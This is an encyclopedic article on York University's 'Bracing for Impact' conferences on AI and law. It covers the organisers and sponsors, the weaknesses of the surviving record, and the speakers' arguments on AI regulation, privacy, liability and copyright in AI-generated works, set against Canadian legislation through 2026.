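# IP Osgoode's "Bracing for Impact: The Artificial Intelligence Challenge" conferences

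## The conferences, their organisers and the surviving record

"Bracing for Impact" is a series of conferences and webinars on artificial intelligence (AI) and the law. It began in Toronto on 2 February 2018, when IP Osgoode, the intellectual property law and technology program at York University's Osgoode Hall Law School, held a one-day conference called "Bracing for Impact: The Artificial Intelligence Challenge". Giuseppina (Pina) D'Agostino, a copyright scholar who founded IP Osgoode in 2008, has led the series throughout. Four in-person conferences took place between 2018 and 2024, with three webinars during the interruption caused by the COVID-19 pandemic.

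The Canadian government's 2017 budget prompted the first conference by committing C$125 million to the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a program to attract and keep academic talent, train more graduate researchers and get the country's main AI centres (Montreal, Toronto-Waterloo and Edmonton) working together. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) was still running the strategy in September 2026, when its executive director, Elissa Strome, gave the interview in Be Giant's *An AI expert on Canada's tech independence*.

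In IP Osgoode's *About (2018)*, the organisers argued that funding was not enough. They said Canada also had to move quickly to put "robust and effective governance structures" in place, because AI would have a huge effect on social, moral and legal norms. D'Agostino added a more commercial reason in Osgoode Hall Law School's press release, *Osgoode Conference Focuses On Vision For Future Of AI Governance In Canada* (2018). She said governments had to set out a vision for AI so that companies would choose to invest in Canada. This commercial case for governance may help explain why CIFAR itself was among the conference's supporters.

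Much of the AI under discussion was machine learning, in which software finds patterns in example data, called training data, instead of following rules that a programmer has written. Gaps in the training data cause faults in the software. Jerome (2018), in *More research, regulation needed to handle artificial intelligence, academics say*, quoted an example from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who spoke at the first conference. Calo said that some cameras warn that people of Taiwanese ancestry have their eyes closed, because the database behind the face-recognition software contained few Taiwanese faces. The whole second conference was about data, and IP Osgoode wrote in its agenda that a large quantity of data does not help much if the data are incomplete or biased.

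### The editions

| Date | Place | Theme | Hosts and main partners | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2018 | Law Society of Ontario, Toronto | AI governance | IP Osgoode; Zvi Meitar Institute, Reichman University; York Centre for Public Policy & Law | Four panels |
| 21 March 2019 | Toronto Reference Library | Data, policy and innovation | IP Osgoode, with Microsoft Canada and other supporters | Five panels and a keynote |
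| Planned for 17 March 2020; postponed | Osgoode Hall Law School, with speakers in Israel | Zooming Out: Emerging Technologies | IP Osgoode; Reichman University | Three joint sessions, a keynote and a fourth session without a topic |
| 22 June 2020 | Online | COVID-19 contact tracing | IP Osgoode; Reichman University; Microsoft Canada | One panel |
| 1 December 2020 | Online | Cyber challenges to human rights | IP Osgoode | One panel |
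| 28 June 2021 | Online | AI's Dirty Footprint | IP Osgoode | A keynote and a panel |
| 9 November 2022 | Osgoode Hall Law School | The Future of AI for Society | IP Osgoode; Reichman University; Microsoft | Three panels and a keynote |
| 7 March 2024 | OneEleven, Toronto | Shaping the AI Challenge for a Healthy, Just Society | Connected Minds; Centre for AI & Society; IP Innovation Clinic | Sessions in four subject areas |

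Reichman University, in Israel, went by the name IDC Herzliya until after the 2021 webinar.

The 2018 panels dealt with AI in industry, intellectual property and commercialization, cybersecurity, and "AI for social good". In 2019 the organisers narrowed the subject to data. IP Osgoode's *AI Data Conference Proceedings* records an opening panel on why AI needs so much data, two on intellectual property and access to data, and two on health care and smart cities. Kang Lee, a developmental neuroscientist at the University of Toronto, gave the lunchtime keynote on "affective" AI, which deals with human emotion.

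D'Agostino (2020) postponed the third conference until the fall when the pandemic arrived, writing, "We now are literally bracing for impact". The law firm Cassels, whose partner Casey Chisick was to chair a panel, had given the date as 17 March 2020 in *Casey Chisick Speaking on "Urban Intelligence and the Emerging City"*. IP Osgoode's *Agenda* has the heading "A Tale of Two Cities" and lists sessions on intellectual property, AI policy and smart cities, which speakers in Toronto and Israel were to share. A fourth session still had "TBC" for its description, chairs and speakers.

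No in-person conference followed that fall, or in 2021. IP Osgoode's *Bracing for Impact Conference* (2022), the invitation to the November 2022 event, advertised it as the first to be held in person since 2019. A series of webinars replaced the third conference. IP Osgoode's *Reflections on Bracing for Impact III*, by the law student Rachel Marcus, calls the online discussion of 22 June 2020 "Bracing for Impact III: Emerging Technologies", which is close to the title of the postponed conference. IP Osgoode (2020) lists the same discussion as the first of a COVID-19 webinar series. "Bracing for Impact III" can therefore mean either a full conference that never met or a single online panel about contact tracing (finding and warning people who have been near an infected person).

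The second webinar, on 1 December 2020, was about cyber threats to human rights. Elif Babaoglu, reporting for IP Osgoode, summarised talks by Irwin Cotler, a former Canadian justice minister, and by speakers from a law firm, a web-intelligence company and Microsoft. IP Osgoode (2021) then announced a third webinar, "AI's Dirty Footprint", on AI's energy use and carbon emissions.

The 2022 conference returned to a full day of panels, on cities, legal practice and health. Lior Zemer, dean of Reichman University's law school, gave a keynote unrelated to AI, on who owns the copyright in works that Jewish prisoners made in Nazi ghettos and concentration camps. York University also launched its Centre for AI & Society that day. Alnajar, a student editor who wrote up the event, traced the centre to a report in which York's AI task force concluded that the university needed an organised research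 unit to study AI's effects on society. The task force was apparently the same body that had supported the 2019 conference. D'Agostino and James Elder, a York professor who studies human and computer vision, became the centre's directors. The centre drew its members from seven faculties and partnered with Microsoft.

By 2024 the hosts had changed. York University's *York conference to advance AI for a healthy, just society* lists them as the new centre, the research program Connected Minds, and the IP Innovation Clinic, where Osgoode students help inventors and start-ups that cannot afford much legal advice. Neither IP Osgoode nor Reichman University was among them. D'Agostino was by then vice-director of Connected Minds, co-director of the centre and director of the clinic, so she seems to have brought the conference name with her. Carys Craig, who spoke at the first conference, has since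 become director of IP Osgoode.

No event after the 2024 conference seems to have carried the name. IP Innovation Clinic's *Events* has entries up to November 2025 and still calls the 2024 conference the "latest instalment" of the series. Its later entries are memorial lectures on intellectual property. IP Osgoode's events since then, including a September 2025 conference on the Canadian copyright case *CCH*, also have different titles.

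### Organisers and funders

D'Agostino had two collaborators from the beginning, both doctoral candidates at Osgoode in 2018. Aviv Gaon, an Israeli lawyer working on intellectual property and AI, already taught at Reichman University as an adjunct. Ian Stedman, an Ontario lawyer, was writing a thesis on Canada's parliamentary ethics laws and had a side interest in algorithmic transparency. Both were press contacts for the series, according to IP Osgoode's *Media*. Gaon chaired a panel in 2019, moderated at the webinars, and by 2022 was a senior lecturer at Reichman. Stedman spoke on the 2019 health panel as a fellow in AI law and ethics at SickKids, Toronto's children's hospital, and later became an assistant professor at York. The three made up the organising committee for the 2022 conference.

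The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a federal funding body, gave the conference a Connection Grant in 2018 and supported it again in 2019. The other supporters in 2018 were CIFAR, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, York's research office and its Lassonde School of Engineering. In *IP Osgoode Conference Focuses on a Collective Vision for the Future* (2019), Osgoode Hall Law School thanked Microsoft Canada, McCarthy Tétrault, the Israeli law firm Naschitz Brandes Amir and York's task force on AI and society for supporting the second conference. Neither of the law school's releases gives the amounts.

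Several of these supporters also supplied speakers. Carole Piovesan of McCarthy Tétrault spoke in 2018, when the firm first sponsored the conference, but by the next conference she had left to co-found her own firm. A partner at Naschitz Brandes Amir was to chair one session and speak at another in the abandoned 2020 program. Microsoft had the largest and longest presence. Its lawyer Dave Green sat on two of the five panels in 2019, and John Weigelt, the national technology officer of Microsoft Canada, sat on a third. Weigelt was also to give the 2020 keynote, and he took part in the first webinar. Other Microsoft staff spoke in December 2020 and in 2022, and York University's *IP Osgoode panel to discuss sustainable innovation and AI's environmental impact* (2021) lists the company's director of energy strategy as a panellist for that June. Microsoft Canada was the sponsor again in 2024.

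This is not unusual for a law conference, and there is no sign that sponsors chose the topics. It matters most for the 2019 panel on whether copyright law should make exceptions for AI training. Green's two fellow panellists were a lawyer for the AI company Element AI and a data scientist at Harvard. Nobody on the panel represented authors or publishers, so what came out of the session is better read, at least in part, as one side's case.

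Norton Rose Fulbright does not appear to have sponsored the conferences, although its lawyers spoke in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022. The organisers did not thank the firm as a funder in the releases for the first two conferences or name it among the hosts in 2022. Its documented help went to a separate IP Osgoode project, a chatbot that gives the public basic information about intellectual property. The same seems true of the power utility Alectra, which took part but was not an apparent sponsor. Its vice president Neetika Sathe spoke in 2019 and 2022 and was on the announced panel for 2021, and D'Agostino represented Alectra at an electricity industry summit eleven days before the 2021 webinar.

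### What the record can show

The recordings are the best evidence of what speakers said. The organisers released video and audio of the 2018 conference. For 2019, IP Osgoode released the audio, and the proceedings page lists seven transcripts, one each for the opening remarks, the keynote and the five panels.

The catalogue entries for the videos need more careful reading. The law school's online archive treats the speakers on each panel as authors, so the industry panel appears as D'Agostino, Kerr and colleagues (2018), *Bracing for Impact*. The entry also lists a "D. Wayne Gittinger", who was not on the panel. Calo held the Lane Powell and D. Wayne Gittinger professorship at the University of Washington, and whoever typed the citation listed part of that title as a separate author.

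Announcements are a good source for dates and sponsors but not for who spoke, although IP Osgoode (2017) asked readers to keep 1 and 2 February 2018 free for an event that lasted only one day. Maura Grossman, a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo, is missing from the 2018 press release and from the biographies in IP Osgoode's *Speakers (2018)*. Yet she sat on the social good panel, whose recording the archive lists under Tarantino, Nonnecke and colleagues (2018), *Bracing for Impact*, and Jerome quoted her at length. The press release listed Jean-Gabriel Castel, an emeritus professor at Osgoode, but he has no biography on the speakers page and does not appear in the archive's lists for the industry, cybersecurity or social good panels, so he may not have spoken. For the 2021 webinar, the newsletter gives Jeff Yurek as the keynote speaker and the later press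 release gives David Piccini, each as Ontario's environment minister. The 2020 agenda shows only whom the organisers hoped to hear.

Journalists outside York wrote little about the series. Jerome's report on the 2018 conference for The Lawyer's Daily, a Canadian legal news service, quotes speakers directly and at length, which makes it reliable for the people it covers, but it covers only Calo and Grossman out of about twenty speakers. It therefore omits Ian Kerr's doubts about the view with which Jerome summed up the day, that "AI is here and society must catch up". According to *Osgoode AI Sets Vision for Canadian Leadership*, a column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, thought that most of society would not feel the effects immediately, and that another period of stagnation in AI was as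 plausible as a transformation.

The Slaw column covers more speakers than Jerome does, but it mixes their talks with other material. It quotes Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's former privacy commissioner, from an interview with a trade publication, and Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, from an article of the year before, so neither quotation can be used as a record of what they said in Toronto.

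The summaries on IPilogue, IP Osgoode's blog, are the most complete written account of the 2018 conference, with a post for each of the four panels listed in IP Osgoode's *Bracing for Impact*. They are second-hand and not independent, since students wrote them for a blog whose editor-in-chief was D'Agostino. Posts on the later events contain errors that a careful editor would have caught. For example, Marcus credited the Toronto company BlueDot with predicting the spread of COVID-19 "as early as December 2018", a year before the outbreak. The summaries are good enough to establish which positions a speaker took, but the recording is a safer source for exact wording or figures.

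## Arguments about regulation, liability and privacy, and the publications that followed

### When to regulate AI

Ryan Calo, who spoke to the 2018 conference by teleconference from the United States, thought it was too early to "top down regulate everything" but considered some regulation of AI inevitable. In remarks quoted in The Lawyer's Daily, he said people expect AI to remake every part of society and yet expect law and legal institutions to stay as they are, which he found "deeply implausible". He argued that unless AI is all hype, the law will have to change somewhere, and he wanted to start wherever there is "a gap between what the law assumes and what is happening" in practice.

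Calo's best example was surgery. Patients trust a human surgeon partly because she went to medical school and passed her boards. Laboratories were already developing autonomous surgical systems, which might one day operate more safely than people, or in places that have no surgeon. But a machine will never go to medical school, so the existing check can't be applied to it. Calo asked what tests should take its place but left the question open.

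Giving the machine the surgeon's exam would not help much. The exam works for people because someone who passes it after years of supervised practice can usually do many related things as well, which nobody can assume of software. Testing the system on the operations themselves and comparing its results with surgeons' results is more promising. *Can Legislation Restrain the Looming ‘Beast’ of Artificial Intelligence?*, a student's IP Osgoode post on the cybersecurity panel, describes a robot whose sutures in 2016 were better and more precise than doctors' sutures. It also warns that ransomware could make such a robot dangerous, a risk that medical boards' exams for surgeons do not cover. A system that keeps learning may also change after its approval, so one test at the start would not be enough.

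Ronald Cohn, the chief pediatrician at SickKids, avoided the certification problem by treating AI as a tool. He said AI helps doctors to predict, prevent and precisely diagnose disease, but the doctor still makes the decision and answers for it. By contrast, according to IP Osgoode's *AI & Industries*, Berkeley professor Deirdre Mulligan warned that professionals in hospitals and criminal courts may rely too heavily on flawed algorithms. If she is right, a doctor's licence can end up certifying judgement that the doctor no longer really exercises.

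Calo's approach depends on officials who can recognise a gap, so he wanted governments to build up technical expertise and to fund research on AI's social effects as well as on AI itself. He also wanted them to think about income tax revenue, which could fall sharply if robots took many jobs in a short time. Finally, he asked for "thoughtful procurement", because courts and other public bodies were buying AI systems without understanding them. This last proposal is the easiest to act on, because a government can refuse a bad product without passing a new statute.

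The weakness is that somebody usually gets hurt before anyone notices a gap. Calo himself said that society was trying out AI on the most vulnerable people, who have the fewest resources to seek redress. They are also the least able to bring a gap to the attention of a court or a minister.

Carole Piovesan, then at McCarthy Tétrault, thought that law and policy are always a step behind innovation, "almost by design" in Slaw's summary of her talk, because both exist to identify problems and then deal with them. She worried that AI now moved too fast for policy makers to anticipate anything, and that businesses were in the same position, since they had to be seen to innovate while also finding the risks in what they sold. Much law does follow innovation, but the delay is partly a choice, because some rules apply before any harm occurs. Regulators approve drugs before anyone may sell them, and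 surgeons need a licence before they operate.

Ian Kerr was unsure whether a transformation was coming, because AI research, which dates back to at least 1956, had gone through productive periods followed by stagnation. He gave even odds that the rapid progress since 2001 would end the same way. Instead, AI has advanced enormously since 2018, and its spread now drives legislation. In June 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) justified a new privacy bill partly by saying that the existing law predates "artificial intelligence (AI) at scale" and deepfakes. Kerr's milder claim, that most of society would not feel the effects immediately, has held up better, since ChatGPT appeared almost five years after he spoke.

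Kerr also warned that the search for ever greater efficiency may raise costs wherever AI is involved, an argument that does not depend on the forecast. He called it a "neo-liberal fantasy" to accept higher prices on the ground that people are getting things they never had before. IP Osgoode's summary of the panel does not explain why costs would rise, but its author suggests that buyers overlook the cost of endless upgrades and of building and monitoring security systems. Cohn, by contrast, said that AI makes clinical trials cheaper and faster. Both could be right, because a hospital that pays less for each trial or scan may order many more of them. The summary has no figures that would settle the question.

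By 2022 the argument had shifted from whether to regulate AI to what kind of rules would count. Osgoode Hall Law School's *Osgoode AI conference looks at potential impact of artificial intelligence* reports that Nye Thomas, who headed the Law Commission of Ontario, told that year's conference he was "not a fan of ethical AI" and wanted "legal AI" instead. Thomas pointed to uses of AI around the world in bail and sentencing, securities regulation and police face recognition. These systems are usually opaque and can endanger human rights, privacy and due process. He presumably preferred law because someone refused bail, for example, needs something to appeal to, which a company's ethics statement does not provide.

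On the panel with D'Agostino and colleagues, Thomas proposed a method for identifying AI systems that have a real effect on society, with a regulator to monitor them. He did not want to regulate all AI because, he observed, many systems that meet the definition have no such effect. He was optimistic that AI under such rules could make a slow and expensive justice system more accessible. Sari Graben, a law professor at Toronto Metropolitan University, was more cautious on the same panel. She argued that legal decisions involve more than applying rules uniformly, and that people need to feel that a human with authority has heard them.

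### Privacy and security

The sharpest disagreement in 2018 was between Roy Keidar, an Israeli lawyer who had advised Israel's National Security Council, and Ann Cavoukian. Keidar accepted that the state should protect privacy, but he argued that freedom also includes safety from terrorism and secure borders, and that the tools governments need to provide these will sometimes intrude on privacy. Cavoukian rejected the choice between privacy and security as a "zero-sum" model. Under her principle of Privacy by Design, engineers build privacy protection into a system from the start so that people can have both.

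An airport that wants its cameras to find a wanted man could store every traveller's face, or it could compare each face with a short list and immediately delete those that don't match. The second system finds the same man and intrudes far less on everybody else, so Cavoukian is right that some of the supposed trade-off comes from bad engineering. But Cavoukian defines privacy as control over one's own data, and no design can leave a suspect in control of the data that the police need to find him. Somebody must also decide who goes on the list, and on how much evidence. Privacy by Design therefore narrows the trade-off, sometimes by a lot, without removing it.

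Canada's House of Commons passed Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, on 18 June 2026, after pushing it through committee, report stage and third reading in one day. The bill then went to the Senate. Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026) reports that the bill lets police compel disclosure of a subscriber's identity on "reasonable grounds to suspect", a lower standard than before. Opposition parties tried to address the privacy concerns, but the government cut off debate, according to Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*. Good engineering can limit what the police see once they have the identity, but Parliament still has to decide how much suspicion is enough. Under Cavoukian's argument, an official who wants to trade away some privacy should first have to show that no less intrusive design would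 work.

Cavoukian predicted that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would make privacy the default throughout the EU and limit companies to using data for the purpose for which they collected it, with fines of up to 4% of global revenue. The regulation took effect in May 2018, three months after the conference. Article 25 requires data protection "by design and by default", so her principle is now formally part of European law.

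Two of the conference's organisers, Gaon and Stedman, worried in *A Call to Action* (2019) that the GDPR forces companies to explain their algorithms, even though it isn't always possible to explain how a machine-learning system reached a result. They thought it too soon to tell, but feared that heavy regulation of data would slow AI down, and they wanted Canada to take more account of machine learning. They wrote that in some situations society will have to become as comfortable with not understanding an AI's decision as it is with not understanding a human one. That comparison seems too generous to AI, because even a judge who is hard to understand has to give reasons, and a higher court can reject them.

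### The governance model in "A Call to Action"

Aviv Gaon and Ian Stedman published the article in the Alberta Law Review while both were doctoral candidates. They thank IP Osgoode for supporting the research, and D'Agostino and Maura Grossman for comments. They cite Calo, Kerr and Cavoukian and share Calo's view that general AI laws were premature, but they do not mention the conference, so it would be wrong to call the article a product of it.

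Their model begins with education. Schools and universities would teach technology along with the social and moral questions it raises. AI engineers would be subject to codes of conduct, and other professions would revise theirs.

The second part is an Agency for Responsible and Ethical AI (AREA), which would report to a minister. Gaon and Stedman adapted the idea from the National Algorithm Safety Board that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had proposed for the United States. AREA would cover medium- and high-risk uses of AI in government and business. It would approve an algorithm before use, inspect it periodically afterwards, and investigate significant failures. A public online registry would list each approved algorithm, its maker and the applicant's intended use. Government policy would set the risk thresholds, and Gaon and Stedman suggested the federal Treasury Board's Algorithmic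 Impact Assessment as a model.

An Emerging Technology Advisory Commissioner (ETAC) would report to Parliament instead. The leaders of all recognised parties would have to agree on the appointment. The commissioner would assemble boards of experts, publish reports, answer questions that the House of Commons referred by resolution, and give individual members confidential advice. The commissioner could not investigate or veto, but the government would have to consult the commissioner and publish reports from both bodies before deploying AI that carried more than a trivial risk, perhaps with an exception for the military. Gaon and Stedman split the work so that a minister would answer for everyday oversight while Parliament had its own experts. They thought the commissioner might be needed only temporarily.

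The maker of Calo's surgical system, for example, would apply to AREA, which would set the tests, and the approval would appear in the registry. Because software can change, inspectors would return to check whether the system still performed as it had in testing. If the system badly injured a patient, AREA would study the failure and report on it. The courts would take over disputes that went beyond the agency's own procedures.

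Gaon and Stedman called their approach "policy first, then law". Policies are easier to change than statutes, and they leave time for agreement to form. But an agency would need a statute behind it to stop a private company from using its own algorithm, and the article refers to "the legislation that creates the Agency". The most consistent reading is that a short law would set up the institutions and policy would fill in the rest. Even so, requiring approval before use is strong regulation to propose for two people who thought general AI law was premature.

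Gaon and Stedman acknowledged the obstacles to oversight. Government can't match what industry pays AI experts. Companies keep their algorithms secret, and some algorithms are too complex to follow even with full access. Canada's rules on lobbying, campaign finance and conflicts of interest are weak, so they expected "tremendous corporate pressure" to keep oversight to a minimum.

### Liability and *Leading Legal Disruption*

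Gaon and Stedman left the question of how to respond when AI harms people outside the scope of their article. The conferences had hardly addressed it either. IP Osgoode's post on the 2018 cybersecurity panel has only one sentence on the subject, which says, without attributing the point to a speaker, that tort liability (the duty to compensate someone for a wrongful injury) may arise if an AI system "goes rogue". None of the five panels in 2019 focused on liability.

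A much fuller treatment came in 2021 with *Leading Legal Disruption*, a collection of 17 chapters edited by D'Agostino, Gaon and Piovesan, with authors from Canada, the United States, Europe and Israel. D'Agostino's announcement of the book, also titled *Leading Legal Disruption*, described it as a reflection of Osgoode's strengths in AI and did not mention the conferences. The abstract of the editors' own chapter, *Leading Legal Disruption Editorial* (2021), does not mention them either. No source describes the book as a product of the conference series, but some of the same people worked on both. Stedman wrote a chapter on how lawyers should choose software, and two of the students who assisted with research, Elif Babaoglu and Rachel Marcus, also wrote up the 2020 webinars.

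Chapter 7 discusses the difficulty of assigning blame. *Artificial Intelligence and Damages* (Benhamou and Ferland, 2021) explains that liability was fairly simple when few parties were involved and a programmer had fixed the range of possible decisions. A modern system may combine sensors, software, data and network services from different suppliers, and it may learn without supervision. A patient injured by a surgical robot would have to work out which of these parties was careless, and might be unable to prove it against any of them.

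The chapter surveys several radical remedies. Lawmakers could make the AI itself a legal person that could owe damages. They could impose strict liability on operators of high-risk technology, who would pay even if they had not been careless. They could also hold operators responsible for autonomous systems as employers are for their employees, extend product liability from goods to services, or make insurance compulsory.

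Benhamou and Ferland argued for a more modest change. They thought existing law already gives victims basic protection, and that courts in most countries could adapt it by demanding more care from the parties and clarifying how they share liability. In the surgical case, the hospital might have to monitor the robot closely and the maker might have to test it more thoroughly. If both fell short, the patient could recover damages from either, and the two would divide the cost between themselves. Judges can start doing this without waiting for a legislature, which is an advantage, but the approach still requires fault. If everyone took proper care and the robot injured the patient anyway, for reasons nobody can reconstruct, the patient bears the loss. Strict liability would put that loss on the operator. The choice between the two approaches depends largely on how common such accidents turn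 out to be.

Benhamou and Ferland also considered how much the defendant should pay. When an AI tool unlawfully uses personal data or intellectual property, the damage is often invisible and hard to price. They suggested using economic methods such as royalty rates, and expected the result to be something like a fixed tariff.

In chapter 8, Karni Chagal-Feferkorn asked whether negligence law could apply to the AI itself. Courts judge a careless person against what a reasonable person would have done. A driverless car can cause the same crash as a human driver, so a court might ask what a reasonable algorithm would have done. A separate article, *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021), noted that several scholars had suggested such a standard without saying how a court would apply it. It proposed a concrete version that allows for the differences between human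 and algorithmic decisions. The aim was to compensate victims and promote safety without discouraging useful technology. But an algorithm has no money, so a court that finds it unreasonable must still decide who pays. The book chapter partly answers this by considering whether the manufacturer, as well as the algorithm, was reasonable.

Martin Kratz, a lawyer whose clients were adopting AI, reviewed the collection in Slaw's *Book Review*. He welcomed the book and recommended the liability chapters to litigators, along with an "excellent" opening chapter on how attackers can trick AI systems. He noted that most chapters are about policy and that many use European examples, which makes the book somewhat less of a "toolkit" than its title suggests. The review mostly describes the book chapter by chapter, and its description of chapter 7 can mislead. Kratz wrote that the chapter concludes with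 solutions such as legal personality and strict liability, but the chapter's abstract recommends adapting current law instead of adopting new principles.

McCarthy Tétrault's lawyers later cited chapter 7 in *Could AI get you sued?* and warned that existing law does not give complete answers. The British Columbia Law Institute published a full report on civil liability for AI in May 2024. *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Blue, 2024) gives driverless taxis and libellous chatbots as examples of what the report covers.

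### What Canada did

Canada tried to pass a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), as part of Bill C-27, which the government tabled in June 2022. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, which later regulations would define. Thomas's proposal to the conference that November was similar, in that he suggested finding the AI that matters and regulating that. AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* records that Bill C-27 died in January 2025 with the prorogation of Parliament, which ends a session and any unfinished government bills.

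The government has not revived AIDA. In June 2026 it announced a national strategy, AI for All, and within two weeks introduced two narrower bills. Bill C-34, on online safety, would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm or violence. According to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), the founder of one AI safety group called it "an important first step" whose effect depends on details still to come. Bill C-36 would replace the country's private-sector privacy law, which is more than 25 years old, and require companies to be open about using automated systems to make significant decisions about people. The worst offences would carry fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, a higher percentage than the GDPR maximum that Cavoukian cited in 2018.

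None of this was in force by the autumn. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, reported on 19 September that the privacy bill's fate depended on the fall session. According to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist expects the bill, if it passes, to take effect only in about 2030, which would be twelve years after Piovesan described law as a step behind.

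Of the positions that speakers took in 2018, Calo's is the closest to Canada's current approach, which addresses problems in separate bills and has no general statute. This is partly accidental, since the government had also wanted a general statute. Canada is further from Gaon and Stedman's model, since neither bill appears to require approval of an algorithm before use or to give Parliament its own technology adviser.

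The body closest to AREA is the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would enforce both the privacy law and the online safety rules. The government describes it as "arm's-length". The digital rights group OpenMedia disagrees. In *Fix Bill C-36*, it objects that Cabinet would appoint the commission, and that the commission would report to the AI minister, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment, while the independent Privacy Commissioner would lose authority over private companies. A similar objection could have been made to AREA, which was also to report to a minister, though Gaon and Stedman had paired it with a commissioner who answered to Parliament.

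## Arguments about copyright, patents and training data

Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 left out copyright, which had been the subject of one conference panel in 2018 and two in 2019. The speakers dealt with two questions. The first is who, if anyone, owns an AI-generated work, meaning a text, picture, tune or invention that an AI system produces with little or no human creative contribution. The second is whether a company infringes copyright when it copies other people's works to train a system. The answers are independent, since a country could refuse copyright in AI-generated pictures and still allow companies to train on other people's works, or do the reverse.

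### Who owns an AI-generated work

D'Agostino and colleagues based the 2018 panel on the premise that the law "does not offer protection for AI creations", which might therefore fall into the public domain, where anyone may copy them. This was roughly true of Canada and the United States, but not of every country. The United Kingdom's copyright statute already gave copyright in computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for them, and Hong Kong, India and New Zealand had similar rules. IP Osgoode (2019), however, lists all four among the places whose constitutions require a human author. The student writers may have mistaken a speaker's list of exceptions to that requirement for a list of places that have it.

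Suppose a café owner in Toronto types "a fox reading a newspaper in the snow" into an image generator and prints the result on her cups. A rival café then copies the picture. On the panel's premise, nobody owns the picture, so the rival can use it.

Yonida Koukio, a master's student, summarised the 2018 discussion for the blog that D'Agostino edited. Aviv Gaon distinguished computer-assisted works, computer-generated works and AI works. In computer-assisted works the computer is only a tool, which an English court had compared to a pen. Gaon expected courts to look for some human ingenuity even where there was almost none, so that they could treat a work as computer-assisted. He relied on an Alberta appeal decision about computer-processed seismic data. A judge who followed this reasoning would give the café owner copyright in the fox because the owner had typed eight words.

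Gaon proposed that the programmer and the computer be joint authors of computer-generated works. The computer's share would go to the public for a short time, or its profits would fund something that benefits the public. The software company would then own part of the fox picture, and the café owner, who thought of it, would own none of it. It is unclear what the rival could do with a picture that was partly in the public domain.

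Carole Piovesan mentioned a more drastic option, legal personality for AI systems, which she said legislators in Estonia were considering. The program could then own the fox, though a person would still have to sue on its behalf and decide how to spend the money. Piovesan also saw a problem with the usual justification for copyright, since recognition and reward cannot motivate software. Carys Craig and Alexandra George, a law lecturer from Sydney, wanted lawyers to revisit the reasons for intellectual property before extending it.

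Those reasons favour the public domain more than most of the panel's proposals did. Slaw quotes an article by Mark Perry and Thomas Margoni, who argued that granting ownership is inefficient if it wouldn't lead any of the possible owners to create more. In the café's case, the software company already has its subscription fee, and the café owner needed a picture whether or not she could stop others from using it. The argument is weaker for an expensive project, such as a film whose makers spend months choosing and rejecting AI footage, but those makers probably contribute enough to qualify as authors under the ordinary rules.

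Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid, who taught at Ono Academic College in Israel and Fordham Law School in New York, opened the 2019 panel. According to The Lawyer's Daily's *Combination of patent law, copyright can protect AI innovation, panel suggests*, she played clips of music, showed paintings and asked the audience which ones a human had made. The reporter thought it was "anyone's guess". Yanisky-Ravid took this as a sign that AI can be creative, autonomous and unpredictable, and even said that it has free choice.

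She had chosen the examples herself, and neither account of the session gives the number of right and wrong guesses. Still, some machine work can compete with human work. The law firm Lenczner Slaght notes in *2025 Snapshot Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that an AI-generated song topped Billboard's chart of country download sales in November 2025. But copyright ownership does not depend on how a work looks or sounds. If two photographers stand side by side and take the same picture, each owns the copyright in her own, and a perfect forgery of a painting gives the forger no copyright in it. The demonstration is more relevant to enforcement, because if nobody can tell the difference, a rule against copyright in machine work depends on people admitting they used a machine.

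Yanisky-Ravid's next argument was better. She said that giving the work to the AI's programmer would be like giving a photograph to the inventor of the camera. This is a good reply to the software company's claim to the fox. But a photograph belongs to the photographer, so the analogy supports the café owner's claim and gives no reason to think the machine is creative. It also draws attention to how little the owner did, since a photographer at least chooses the angle, the light and the moment.

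Her own proposal, "AI for hire", treats the AI system as an agent and is based on the rule that an employer owns what employees create in their jobs. The café owner gave the instructions, so she would presumably own the fox. But the software company could argue that it was the employer, because the program runs on its computers and the café only rents it. *Rise of the Machines* (Vescovo, 2023) later proposed a similar right for either the machine's owner or the person who commissioned the work, with the AI listed only as the "source".

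The 2018 panel discussed treating AI as an employee, which Koukio thought would need only minimal changes to copyright law. Canadian law would need larger changes, because the employee is still the author even though the employer owns the copyright, and the term normally runs for the author's life plus 70 years, which cannot be applied to a program. Ward (2019) reports in *Fordham 27 (Report 7)* that Yanisky-Ravid herself said at a Fordham conference a month after the Toronto panel that copyright in non-human works "brings with it a lot of questions". Another speaker there, Katherine Stephens, questioned the economic benefit of such copyright.

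Dave Green, Microsoft's assistant general counsel for intellectual property, asked what behaviour copyright is supposed to encourage and whether it matters that a human made the work, but did not say who should own a picture like the fox. He also asked what no longer requiring a human author would mean for intent, infringement and liability. If the fox closely resembles a living illustrator's fox, for example, the illustrator can now sue the café or the software company. If the law treated the program as the author, both might argue that the program did the copying and that they had never seen her work. "AI for hire" could avoid this, but only if the picture's owner were also liable for the copying.

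Green suggested that patent law might offer protection where copyright does not, but he said that the output may not be new enough for a patent and that infringement is hard to detect when the software runs in a remote data centre. The suggestion does not help the café, because a patent could cover a new method of generating pictures but not the picture of the fox.

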